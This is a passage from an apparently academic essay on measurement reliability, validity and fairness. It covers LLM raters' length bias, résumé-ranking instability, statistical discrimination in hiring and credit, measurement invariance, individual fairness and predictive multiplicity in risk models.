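If everyone had the same access, the reliability would be 100/125, or 0.80, and the correlation would be 0.89. The bias makes the scores slightly more reliable but clearly less valid. Lee and Harris note that any variance from bias that enters a reliability coefficient counts as true-score variance and raises the coefficient.

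Kishore's simulated ratings of students' requests to a professor show that a biased measure can pass many checks. The simulated language models rated longer requests higher, and the simulated human raters did not. The average over three models and four prompts had a generalizability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters, well above the usual benchmark of 0.70. The two averages were also almost equal. The models' average even agreed better with individual human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.72) than the human raters agreed with one another (about 0.63), partly because averaging twelve ratings had removed most of the noise. Correcting the 0.88 for random error in both averages gives about 0.98, which looks like near-perfect validity.

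Kishore found the bias only by checking whether the gap between the panel's score and the human average depended on length. The panel's score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human average for every standard deviation of length (9.5 words), so a student who wrote 19 extra words would gain nearly half a point on a scale from 0 to 5.

Length had also inflated the reliability figures. The variance treated as real differences between requests was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the human raters. If this variance had been 0.871 for the models too, with the same amount of error, the generalizability of a single rating would have been 0.69 instead of 0.74.

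The check exposed the bias only because someone suspected length and the human raters did not share the preference for it. If the raters had rewarded length just as much, the gap would not have changed with length.

### Steadier but less accurate

In Chen and Xiao's résumé experiment, the keyword program BM25 changed far fewer of its decisions than Llama-3.1-8B when the presentation changed, but it was no better than guessing at finding the stronger candidate. This is consistent with the ceiling, because reliability limits how valid a measure can be but doesn't guarantee that it is valid.

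There would be a contradiction only if the language model had done better than its own instability allows. These figures are shares of correct decisions, so the square-root formula doesn't apply directly, but a similar limit is easy to work out. When two presentations of the same pair lead to different decisions, at most one of the decisions can be right. Averaged over both presentations, then,

share of correct decisions ≤ 1 − (flip rate / 2)

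Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate of 29.6 percent limits its accuracy to 85 percent. Some of the flips involved equally qualified candidates, for whom no order is correct. If every flip had fallen on a pair with a right answer, the limit would be about 82 percent, still above the model's actual accuracy of 78.1 percent. That accuracy is pooled across all five presentations, for which the limit is looser. BM25's limit is 98 percent, but it was right in only 48.8 percent of pairs.

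The comparison also matters for deciding which system to improve. An employer could have the language model score several presentations of each résumé and average the results, which should reduce the instability somewhat. BM25 has almost no instability to remove, so its accuracy would stay near chance even with averaging.

### Moss's case for validity without reliability

Pursuing consistent scores can change what a test measures. *Reframing Reliability for Writing Assessment* (O'Neill, 2011) recounts that the American College Entrance Examination Board gave up its essay examinations in 1941. The official reason was the war, but the board had already found the SAT far more reliable and efficient. Essay tests revived in the 1960s, after ETS researchers developed a way to get raters to agree. O'Neill writes that people who assessed writing had concentrated on agreement between raters and paid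 much less attention to other sources of error, such as a badly designed essay question.

Pamela Moss, an education researcher, challenged the view that validity requires reliability in her 1994 article *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* In conventional scoring, raters who don't know the student judge separate pieces of work independently, and someone combines their scores. Moss proposed an alternative from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Readers who know the student's situation consider all the work together, test their reading of each piece against the rest, and argue from the evidence until they can justify a conclusion. If two readers disagree at first, they have a reason to look at the work again. Moss concluded that agreement between independent raters is one way to support a judgement, but that a judgement can be valid without it.

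Some writing programmes work much like this. *Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on the theory of writing assessment, mentions one in which three teachers discuss a student's portfolio and decide together. It also reports Brian Huot's argument that conventional scoring removes a text's context and then has to create a new one, by training the raters, before they can agree.

Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that the answer depends on what "reliability" means. If it means particular statistics, such as KR-20 or a correlation between raters, Moss is right, because those statistics suit only some problems. If it means the credibility of the evidence for the intended conclusion, validity is impossible without it. Someone who accepts weak evidence uncritically may reach a correct conclusion by luck, but Mislevy would not call that conclusion valid.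 Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, likewise blamed inconsistent definitions for much of the controversy and proposed a single definition that does not depend on any statistical model.

Mislevy's distinction settles part of the dispute. If reliability means credible evidence, then the claim that validity requires reliability is close to true by definition, but the claim no longer gives a tester anything to calculate. Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues (2002) take a similar view in *Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment*, where they treat reliability and validity as properties of an argument and the familiar formulas only as working tools.

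Moss's argument is strongest against the demand that raters work alone, but consistency is still necessary because the result of a discussion can also depend on chance. Three teachers may agree because one is senior or persuasive. A school could check for this by giving some portfolios to a second group of three who know the programme equally well. If the two groups often reached different decisions, a student's result would depend on which group read the portfolio, and the limit on correct decisions would apply to the groups as it does to résumé software.

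Moss could object that the comparison would be unfair because a second group would not know the student as well as the first. That will sometimes be true, and the school would then have to rely on the teachers' written reasons. An outsider can check those for factual errors but not easily for consistency.

Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998) argued in *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing* for keeping both approaches but giving judgement in context a larger role. Moss's position did not become standard. According to *Theory Under Construction*, mainstream measurement theory continued to treat reliability as a precondition of validity.

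### Raters who disagree for good reasons

The three mental health experts, who disagreed over principles, had an intraclass correlation of 0.269. That would normally cap the correlation between a typical expert's ratings and any outcome at √0.269, or 0.52. But the cap assumes that the differences between one expert's ratings and the others' are unrelated to the outcome. If one expert is right about what helps people in distress, that expert's distinctive judgements are evidence about patients' recovery, and the expert's ratings could have a correlation with recovery above 0.52. We cannot tell from the coefficient alone whether there is such an expert, or which one it is.

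Asking each expert to rate the same responses again after some weeks would at least help separate disagreement due to settled views from disagreement due to noise. If the repeat ratings correlated at 0.90, about 27 percent of the variation in an expert's ratings would reflect differences between responses that all three experts recognised, 63 percent would reflect the expert's own settled view, and 10 percent would be noise. If they correlated at 0.30, nearly all the disagreement would be noise, and better instructions or more careful rating might reduce it.

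Some traditions require people to agree on one understanding of a construct before they can establish its content validity. For contested constructs, Jacobs and Wallach ask only that people state which understanding they are using. If the experts still disagree, a company building a safety filter could choose one account of a good response, explain the choice, and test whether raters who accept that account agree. It could also keep the experts' ratings separate and report how the filter performs by each standard.

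Averaging the experts' ratings is easier and gives a higher reliability coefficient. The average rating from 20 experts with the same mix of views would have a reliability of about 0.88. If half of them rated a response 1 out of 5 because it refused to offer advice, and the other half rated it 5 for the same reason, the average would reliably be 3, even though none of them gave it that rating.

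## When scores are less reliable for some groups

Random error raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it favours nobody on average. It can still disadvantage a group whose scores contain more error than other groups' scores. In a 1972 article on racism and sexism in hiring, the economist Edmund Phelps described one way this can happen. Aigner and Cain (1977) criticised his model in detail in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*.

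### What an employer should infer from a score

An employer sees an applicant's test score y, which is true skill q plus unrelated random error, and wants to predict q. The straight line that predicts best has the slope

cov(q, y) / var(y) = var(q) / var(y) = reliability

because the error adds nothing to the covariance. Skill and score have the same average, a, and the line passes through it. The prediction is therefore the estimated true score of the classical theory:

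estimated skill = a + reliability × (y − a)

In Phelps's model, the employer estimates how qualified an applicant is from their test score, their group's average score, and the test's reliability for that group. Suppose two groups both average 50, and one person from each scores 65. If the test has a reliability of 0.9 for the first group, the estimate for its member is 50 + 0.9 × 15, or 63.5. If the reliability is 0.6 for the second group, the estimate for its member is 59. The advantage reverses for scores below the average. If both people score 35, the estimates are 36.5 for the first and 41 for the second.

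An employer who paid people according to these estimates would pay both groups the same on average. Aigner and Cain define economic discrimination against a group as unequal average pay for equal average productivity, so they denied that the model shows it. But within the second group, skilled workers would be underpaid and unskilled workers overpaid. Workers whose true skill is 65, for example, would receive an average estimate of 59 in the second group, compared with 63.5 in the first.

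Phelps mostly assumed that Black workers had a wider spread of true skill than white workers but the same amount of test error, which made the test more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this implausible and assumed instead that the test was less reliable for Black workers. They cited evidence that the SAT, an American college admissions test, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students.

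The gains and losses no longer cancel out if employers hire only workers with high estimated skill. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example in which a test measures white workers' skill perfectly and provides no information about Black workers' skill, although both groups are equally skilled. A minimum wage keeps employers from hiring anyone whose estimated skill is not above average. They hire half the white workers and no Black workers, since every Black worker's estimate equals the average. Aigner and Cain thought this more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market.

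Employers might also pay less for a worker whose skill is uncertain. If true skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, it typically differs from the estimate by about 3.2 points at a reliability of 0.9 and 6.3 points at 0.6. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could account for wage gaps of 10 to 30 percent. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers, employers less averse to risk would bid up the underpaid group's wages, and a large wage penalty would create demand for better tests. These arguments rely on competition, so they apply less well to a school district or a court.

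### One cut-off or two

Many organisations compare everyone's score with the same cut-off. Each of the two groups above has true scores with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If a job requires a true score of at least 60, about 16 percent of each group qualify. The table assumes normal distributions and compares a single cut-off of 60 on the test with a rule that requires an estimated true score of 60.

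| Rule | Reliability in the group | Share of the group selected | Qualified people rejected | Unqualified people among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score of at least 60 | 0.9 | 17% | 16% | 22% |
| Test score of at least 60 | 0.6 | 22% | 29% | 49% |
| Estimate of at least 60 | 0.9 | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Estimate of at least 60 | 0.6 | 10% | 57% | 31% |

The single cut-off selects more people from the group with noisier scores, because the cut-off is high and error spreads the scores out, pushing more of them above it. It also makes the wrong decision for 15 percent of that group, compared with 6 percent of the other, which hurts qualified members and benefits unqualified ones. An auditor who compared only selection rates would miss these errors and might conclude that the test favoured that group.

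Using the estimates reduces wrong decisions in the noisier group to 12 percent. It does this by setting the passing score at 66.7 for that group and 61.1 for the other, so a person who scores 65 passes or fails depending on their group. This rule also rejects more than half the qualified people in the noisier group. An employer who cares only about the total number of mistakes would prefer it, but a qualified applicant from the noisier group would not.

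If the job required a true score of only 40, the adjusted rule would set the cut-off at 38.9 for the first group and 33.3 for the second, so the group with noisier scores would have the lower cut-off. Adjusting by group therefore helps that group when the required score is below average and harms it when the required score is above average.

### Teachers of low-scoring students

Teachers' value-added scores are an example of how reliability can differ between groups even when no one treats the groups differently. In a draft of *Does the Precision and Stability of Value-Added Estimates of Teacher Performance Depend*, Stacy, Guarino and colleagues (2012) used records from an unnamed American state for 2001 to 2007. They calculated scores for fourth- and sixth-grade mathematics teachers and checked how well one year's score predicted the next, then compared teachers by their classes' previous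 test results.

The reported coefficient is nearly identical to the year-to-year correlation. With one common scoring model, it was 0.137 for fourth-grade teachers with classes in the lowest quarter in both years, and about 0.276 for those with classes in the middle half. If we read the coefficient as the share of variance due to lasting differences, a teacher who scores 10 points above the average of similar teachers has an estimated lasting advantage of 1.4 points in the first group and 2.8 in the second. Both coefficients are low, partly because the model compared teachers only with colleagues in the same school. Removing that restriction raised them, but the groups still differed.

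The gap persisted when Stacy and colleagues randomly dropped students until every teacher had exactly 12, so class size does not explain it. The test is a more likely cause. State tests typically have 40 to 50 multiple-choice questions, most aimed at students near the state's proficiency level. A student far below that level gets most of them wrong or guesses, so the score is a poor measure of how much the student has learned. The differences between actual and predicted results were more variable for students with low previous scores, and also for Black students, Hispanic students and those who received free or reduced-price school lunches.

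The evidence is more mixed for race and poverty than for previous achievement. In fourth grade, the coefficient was often about half as large for teachers with the highest shares of poor or Hispanic students as for those with the lowest shares, but a second scoring model showed no significant differences. In sixth grade, the difference in the first model was significant only for Hispanic students, and only with classes cut to 12. In the 2013 version, Stacy and colleagues narrowed the claim to students' previous achievement and reported that stability was typically 25 to more than 50 percent higher for teachers of initially higher-performing students. "Twice as high" is therefore correct for some comparisons in the draft but too strong as a general description.

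Measurement error may not explain all of the lower stability. According to the 2018 journal version, teachers of low-performing students also tend to have more temporary variation from year to year, and some of that variation may be real. But a district that uses one year's score to grant tenure is trying to predict lasting performance, and temporary variation makes that prediction less accurate, just as measurement error does.

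Many researchers and districts already shrink noisy scores towards the average, using a version of the formula above. Stacy and colleagues included such a method, but in its common form it assumes that every student's result is equally noisy, so it corrects for small classes but not for students whose progress is harder to measure. In a policy simulation in the 2013 version of their paper, teachers of certain students were more likely than others to face sanctions.

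### Credit files with little in them

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for the same problem in American credit scores. They linked credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers to property records and a marketing database, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to an ethnic minority. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score that ranks people by their risk of default.

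Blattner and Nelson checked whether mortgage applicants, accepted or not, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years. They used other debts because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on. Studying accuracy among borrowers alone would be misleading, because lenders have already turned away the people they considered riskiest.

The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. It was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest. The share of variation in default risk that the scores explained was 18 percent lower for minority applicants and 16 percent lower for the lowest-income quarter.

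One possible cause was that developers fit a single model to a population in which minorities are few. Blattner and Nelson built their own models with up to 219 variables, then trained separate ones for each group and gave the groups equal weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much. Differences in the length, variety and default history of people's credit files mattered more, accounting for roughly half of the gap in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

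A credit file with two accounts is like a test with two questions, because two other accounts might have produced a quite different score. Short files don't explain the whole gap between groups. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of the rest may arise because poorer people's incomes are more volatile, which would make default harder to predict even from a perfect record of the past. This volatility would limit prediction without making the score a less reliable measure of the person's present position.

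To find out how the noise affects lending, they built a model of mortgage lenders who combine a credit score with other information and give less weight to whatever is noisier, as Phelps's employer does. They estimated that the error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. In the simulation, making the scores equally precise raised minority applicants' approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from people whom lenders had wrongly rejected.

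For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also identified people whom lenders had wrongly approved. More precise scores help a group's good borrowers but don't necessarily help the group as a whole. The low-income estimate is also less certain, because Blattner and Nelson's method for identifying borrowers on the margin of approval worked less well for that group. Both results assume that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and take that into account.

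Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) dispute the conclusion that better algorithms can do little. In *Credit Scores*, they trained a machine learning model on credit reports from a panel of one million households and compared it with a conventional score. The model's AUC averaged about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the conventional score, and accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The model performed better on short files and histories of default, and gave less weight to the length of credit history.

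The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a better model can narrow a gap in accuracy without closing it. Blattner and Nelson asked whether flexible models would make accuracy equal across groups, while Albanesi and Vamossy showed that a better model could raise accuracy most where it had been lowest. The populations also differed. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied consumers in general, using data that did not record race and gave only a ZIP code for each person's address. A lender should probably try a better model before concluding that thin files cause the gap, but it cannot assume that the model will make up for information missing from the files.

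### Why equal prediction is not enough

Lenders and employers often defend a score by showing that it predicts the same outcome for everyone who has it, whatever their group. This is the criterion in Cleary's influential 1968 definition of test bias, under which a test is unbiased if the line that predicts a later outcome from the score is the same in every group.

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, argue for a different criterion. Measurement invariance holds if people with the same true level of an attribute have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Writing X for the score, θ for the attribute, Y for the later outcome and G for the group, the two conditions are

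equal prediction: f(Y | X, G) = f(Y | X)

measurement invariance: f(X | θ, G) = f(X | θ)

Borsboom and colleagues rely on proofs by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that, when two groups differ in the attribute being measured, a test usually cannot both measure them the same way and make the same predictions from equal scores. Kelley's formula shows why. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8 in two groups and treats equally skilled people alike, but the groups' average skills are 50 and 45. Among people who score 60, the average true skill is 58 in the first group and 57 in the second.

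Now suppose the test scores everyone in the second group 1.25 points too low. Their average score falls to 43.75, and those who score 60 have an average skill of 45 + 0.8 × 16.25, or 58. The two groups' prediction lines now coincide exactly because of this bias. An auditor who checked only for equal prediction would approve the biased test and reject the fair one.

Two groups can also have the same prediction line when one group's scores contain larger errors. Suppose one group has true scores with a standard deviation of 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 5, while the other has 20 and 10. Reliability is 0.8 in both groups, and if their averages are equal, so are their prediction lines, but the typical error is twice as large in the second group. A group whose true scores vary less will have a lower reliability coefficient even if its errors are the same size. Testers should therefore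 compare groups' standard errors of measurement as well as their reliability coefficients.

Researchers who have several indicators of the same construct can test for invariance directly. Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, write each indicator in group g as

x = τ_g + λ_g·ξ + δ_g

where ξ is the construct, τ_g is an offset, λ_g is how strongly the indicator responds to the construct, and δ_g is the error. Full invariance requires the same offset, the same response and the same amount of error in each group. Their example is an insurer that treats a permanent job as a sign of a reliable driver. If Black people are less likely than white people to hold such jobs but no less reliable, a permanent job says less about a Black driver.

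In Kraus and Kern's simulations, one shared model predicted health more accurately for the subgroups than the seemingly natural fix of fitting a separate model for each group, because the separate models erased real differences between the groups. The simulated indicators worked equally well for both groups, which gave the shared model an advantage it might not have with real data.

Even an invariant test can produce unequal error rates. Suppose the noisier test from the table of cut-offs has the same measurement error in two groups, one with an average true score of 50 and the other 45. With a cut-off of 60, about 63 percent of the people it selects from the lower-scoring group are unqualified, compared with 49 percent from the other group. Fewer people in the lower-scoring group are truly above 60, so people whose scores were raised by error make up a larger share of those selected. Borsboom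 and colleagues show that equalizing these error rates would require different cut-offs for the two groups, which most people consider unfair. The test should therefore be invariant, but a cut-off still has to be chosen.

### Reducing the difference

A tester first has to find out whether reliability differs between groups, which takes more people than most audits include. One subgroup in the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal had 33 people. In a sample that size, a retest correlation of 0.80 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.63 to 0.90. A tester needs about 115 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.90. Publishing the interval for each group would help readers distinguish evidence of equal reliability from a sample too small to show a difference.

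Better data can remove part of the problem without treating equal scores differently. Raising a test's reliability from 0.6 to 0.9 by repetition alone would take six equivalent tests, a heavy burden to put on one group. Tests tailored to each group, which Aigner and Cain suggested, may achieve more with less testing. Similarly, a state could add easier questions to measure low-scoring students' progress better. For teacher ratings, more years of data may not be enough. When Stacy and colleagues combined two years of sixth-grade results, the stability coefficient was 0.181 for teachers of the lowest-scoring classes and about 0.490 for those of the middle half, although these estimates were imprecise.

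In credit, the missing repayment data can only come from making loans. Blattner suggests, in an article republished by Stanford Graduate School of Business, that lenders approve some people with fairly low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. The lender bears the losses, and borrowers who default end up with worse credit records, so the loans need to be small enough for people to recover from a mistake.

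An organisation can also have a person review scores near the cut-off instead of deciding automatically. If it reviewed scores within one standard error of 60, the review ranges for the two groups in the table of cut-offs would be 56.7 to 63.3 and 51.8 to 68.2. Reviewers would see 16 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second. Reviewers would need fresh evidence, such as a work sample or proof of rent payments, because a second opinion on the same noisy score could add another error.

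Setting the width of the band by race would raise the same objection as separate cut-offs, and Blattner and Nelson note that American law forbids credit models from using protected-group membership. A lender could instead base the width on the number of accounts in the applicant's file. A white applicant with two accounts would then get the same review as a Black applicant with two, and more of the reviews would still go to the group with more thin files.

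## Whether an unreliable score is unfair to the person scored

A comparison of error rates between groups cannot settle a complaint from one person. An applicant whose score fell because of a file format may feel cheated even if they belong to no group with noisier scores. Whether the complaint is justified depends on what fairness to an individual requires. The best-known answer in computer science, individual fairness, requires an institution to treat similar people similarly, which sounds much like Jacobs and Wallach's question about reliability.

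### The formula for individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote the requirement as

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M is the decision procedure. M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, so Mx might be a 90 percent chance of admission to a university and a 10 percent chance of rejection. D measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are, and d measures how much the people differ in ways that matter for the decision, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest. The difference in their probabilities, D, may not exceed the relevant difference between them, d.

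One of the measures that Dwork and colleagues suggest for D is the statistical distance:

D = ½ × the sum of |P(a) − Q(a)| over all outcomes a

where P(a) and Q(a) are the two people's probabilities of outcome a. With only two outcomes, this is the difference in their chances of admission.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes two applicants from the same high school who have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth is irrelevant to admission, the distance between them is tiny, say 0.01. Individual fairness limits the gap in their treatment to that distance. The procedure gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance, a gap of 0.2, which is twenty times the limit.

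This procedure could be perfectly reliable. If it gave the applicants 0.9 and 0.7 every time, a retest would reveal no problem, because a retest compares each applicant's score only with that applicant's earlier score.

A procedure can also be individually fair but unreliable. Dwork and colleagues note that giving everyone the same probabilities always satisfies their condition. Suppose a university admits applicants by lottery, with a 10 percent chance for each. The distance between any two people's chances is zero, so the lottery is individually fair under any definition of similarity. If the university held the draw twice, the results would agree for 82 percent of applicants (0.9² + 0.1²), but that is the rate expected by chance, so the lottery has no test-retest reliability.

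The formula cannot detect this kind of noise in any procedure, because it compares people's chances of each result, not the results drawn from those chances. If x and y are the same person, both sides are zero whatever M does. The formula can detect some other failures of reliability. If x and x′ are two files from one applicant and the distance between them is zero, M has to give both files the same chances. Hiring software could therefore satisfy the formula for every file format and still give an applicant different results on different runs.

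In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that definitions of fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. In Fleisher's example, the two applicants are that evidence. Someone whose score merely changes on a rerun has no second person to compare themselves with, so on this view their complaint would have to be about something other than fairness.

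### Where the two requirements conflict

A fixed cut-off makes decisions easy to repeat, but it usually violates the formula. The probability of passing is 0 just below the cut-off and 1 just above it, so the difference in treatment is 1 even between people who are almost identical. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan's similar objection that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

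To satisfy the formula, a university has to let the chance of admission rise gradually. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. The university could reject everyone below 50, admit everyone above 70, and give the rest a chance of

(score − 50) / 20

Applicants who score 59 and 61 then have chances of 45 and 55 percent. The gap of 0.10 equals the distance between the two applicants, so the rule is individually fair. But an applicant who scores 60 has a 50 percent chance, and a second draw would reverse that applicant's result half the time. With a fixed cut-off of 60 and error-free scores, no result would change, but the applicants with 59 and 61 would get opposite results.

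Near a cut-off, individual fairness may require decisions that are less repeatable. The probabilities used to make those decisions can still be perfectly reliable, so a tester of such a system has to report the reliability of the probabilities and the decisions separately.

### Who decides which people are similar

The formula can't be applied without a value for d. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the availability of such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Ideally, it would capture how similar people truly are. Failing that, it could be the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also noted that institutions already use such metrics, such as the credit scores lenders rely on.

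Jacobs and Wallach object that the phrase "as agreed upon by society" hides the difficulty. Similarity between people is an essentially contested construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways, which vary with context and may conflict. Even with a single understanding, someone would have to measure subjective or personal aspects of life. Jacobs and Wallach make a related criticism of Joseph and colleagues, whose version of individual fairness selects people by their "quality" and assumes that it can be measured accurately.

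Publishing the metric d is better than leaving it buried in a model, because it gives people something definite to dispute, but it doesn't make d accurate. If noise in credit scores gives two equally dependable borrowers very different scores, a metric based on those scores would allow a lender to treat them differently. Anyone using d to judge a system should first test whether d is reliable.

Fleisher's objections would hold even if the metric were measured without error. One is that a procedure can treat similar people similarly and still be plainly unfair. Examples are a university that rejects every applicant and a court whose software raises everyone's risk score by the same unjustified amount.

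Choosing the similarity metric also requires a prior judgement about fairness. Fleisher compares two universities that both take race into account. The first uses a model that favours white applicants and predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. A metric for the second university might count a white applicant with 1400 points and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar. Someone could construct a metric for each university under which it satisfies the formula, and the concept of similarity doesn't determine which metric to use.

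Some researchers have tried to learn the similarity metric from human judges. Fleisher replies that averaging many judgements would not remove any prejudice the judges share. A single number may also be the wrong way to represent the judgement. An admissions officer may be unable to rank a gifted violinist against an applicant who ran a homeless shelter. Often a slightly better grade for the violinist would not settle the matter, as it would if the two were exactly equal. Fleisher takes such cases as a sign that some values have no common scale.

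Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one useful tool among several and cannot serve as the definition of fairness. That seems right, and a more explicit procedure can make the tool safer to use. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose that evaluators first list the factors that justify different outcomes and those that do not. People who are alike on the justifying factors should then have the same distribution of benefits and harms, however they differ on the others. People may still disagree about which factors justify different outcomes, but critics can see which ones the evaluators chose. The condition still doesn't require reliable scores, because a lottery with equal odds would also satisfy it.

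An older ideal of individual justice holds that people deserve to be assessed on their own case. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that a model can satisfy individual fairness and still fall short of this ideal, because it generalises between people who share features. Greater reliability would not help, since the model would only make the same generalisation more consistently.

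### How often equally good models disagree

Even if a model gives a person the same score on every run, training on a slightly different sample of past cases might have produced another model that was about as accurate but scored that person differently. Researchers call such differences between similarly accurate models predictive multiplicity.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure the problem with a statistic they call self-consistency, the probability that two models trained by the same process on different samples will agree about a person. If B₀ of B models predict one outcome and B₁ predict the other, then

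self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B·(B − 1))

Researchers trained 100 models on resampled versions of a public dataset about defendants whom COMPAS had scored. All 100 made the same prediction for one person, a self-consistency of 1. For another person they split about evenly, which gives a self-consistency of roughly 0.5, the lowest value possible with many models.

Cases like the second person's were common. When Cooper and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7. At 0.7, about 18 models in 100 disagree with the majority. For nearly a quarter of people, self-consistency was close to 0.5, which means the models split almost evenly between the two predictions. These were new models trained on the same records, so the figures do not describe the commercial COMPAS scores.

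*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Singh and Castillo (2026), found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a prisoner will return to prison. They built 78 simple scoring models from the records of about 17,500 releases, all with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models agreed about a random person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the cut-off.

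Singh and Castillo also proved how low agreement could have been. For a large set of models with an average error rate L, the minimum is close to

1 − 2L(1 − L)

If the 78 models were each wrong about 35 percent of the time, they could have agreed as little as 54 percent of the time. They agreed far more often because they tended to make the same mistakes.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because they varied different things. Cooper and colleagues resampled the training data for each model, while Singh and Castillo kept the data fixed and searched for different scoring rules. Singh and Castillo also required that a worse record never lower a person's risk score. They suggest that this requirement and their limits on group differences ruled out many of the models that would have disagreed. The amount of arbitrariness therefore depends on which alternative models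 a developer considers acceptable.

High agreement between the models is only limited comfort to the people they score. Singh and Castillo began their search with models that were correct in about 65 percent of cases in the test data. If the 78 models were about as accurate, any two of them would both be wrong for roughly 30 percent of people.

An arbitrary score also does not necessarily lead to an arbitrary decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained one model on one year of past admissions and another on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they placed 73.2 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.49 tenths. The 73.2 percent figure is not comparable with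 the 91 percent agreement in Catalonia, because two models can disagree much more easily when there are ten categories than when there are two.

Each application carried a score from one of the models, chosen at random, and the admissions officers did not know which. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions.

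The evidence is slightly weaker than that. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so the experiment cannot rule out that the better score improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cut-off. Applicants lack these protections when an employer's software rejects them automatically.

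### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by an employer or lender, on its own, usually wrongs nobody. They consider three meanings of "arbitrary". It might mean unpredictable, but applicants have no general right to predict whom an employer will hire. It might mean that no rule governed the decision, but an algorithm is a rule. The most plausible meaning is that the decision was unreasonable, which for a private employer means using a tool that serves the employer's own aims badly.

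Creel and Hellman think it would be odd for an applicant to complain that an unreliable score serves the employer's interests poorly. The complaint assumes that the employer owes applicants a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and they see no reason to believe in such a duty. Refusing to hire someone because of race would be wrong even if it served the employer's interests. An employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may also wrong applicants, because they relied on the announcement.

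They give a similar answer to the demand that like cases be treated alike. Two people are alike only with respect to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but very unequal at basketball. If software meant to find good widget makers picks one and rejects the other, it again fails to serve the employer's aims as well as it could.

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers use the same system. An applicant who loses one job to a system's quirk has had bad luck, but the same quirk in a system that dominates the market can exclude the applicant from a whole line of work. Separate systems can also have this effect if their developers train them on the same data. Creel and Hellman think the moral problem is the exclusion, which would need a justification even if the system were accurate. Arbitrariness matters indirectly, because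 exclusion by an arbitrary system has no justification.

The opposing view is that people are owed reasons that stay consistent from one occasion to the next. Fleisher notes that on many accounts fairness requires an institution to be able to justify its treatment of a person to that person. The fact that someone sent a PDF does not justify giving them a low score for extraversion. Cooper and colleagues say that arbitrary classifications are intuitively unfair and raise serious concerns about the legitimacy of automated decisions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) adds that patients cannot meaningfully consent to medical decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models.

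Creel and Hellman think explanations are valuable for purposes such as exposing the use of race, showing applicants what to improve, and letting them correct false data. But each depends on a fairly reliable score. An applicant who is told to gain more experience learns nothing useful if a second run would have given a higher score. So even if nobody has a right to a non-arbitrary decision, unreliable scores can defeat the protections that Creel and Hellman accept.

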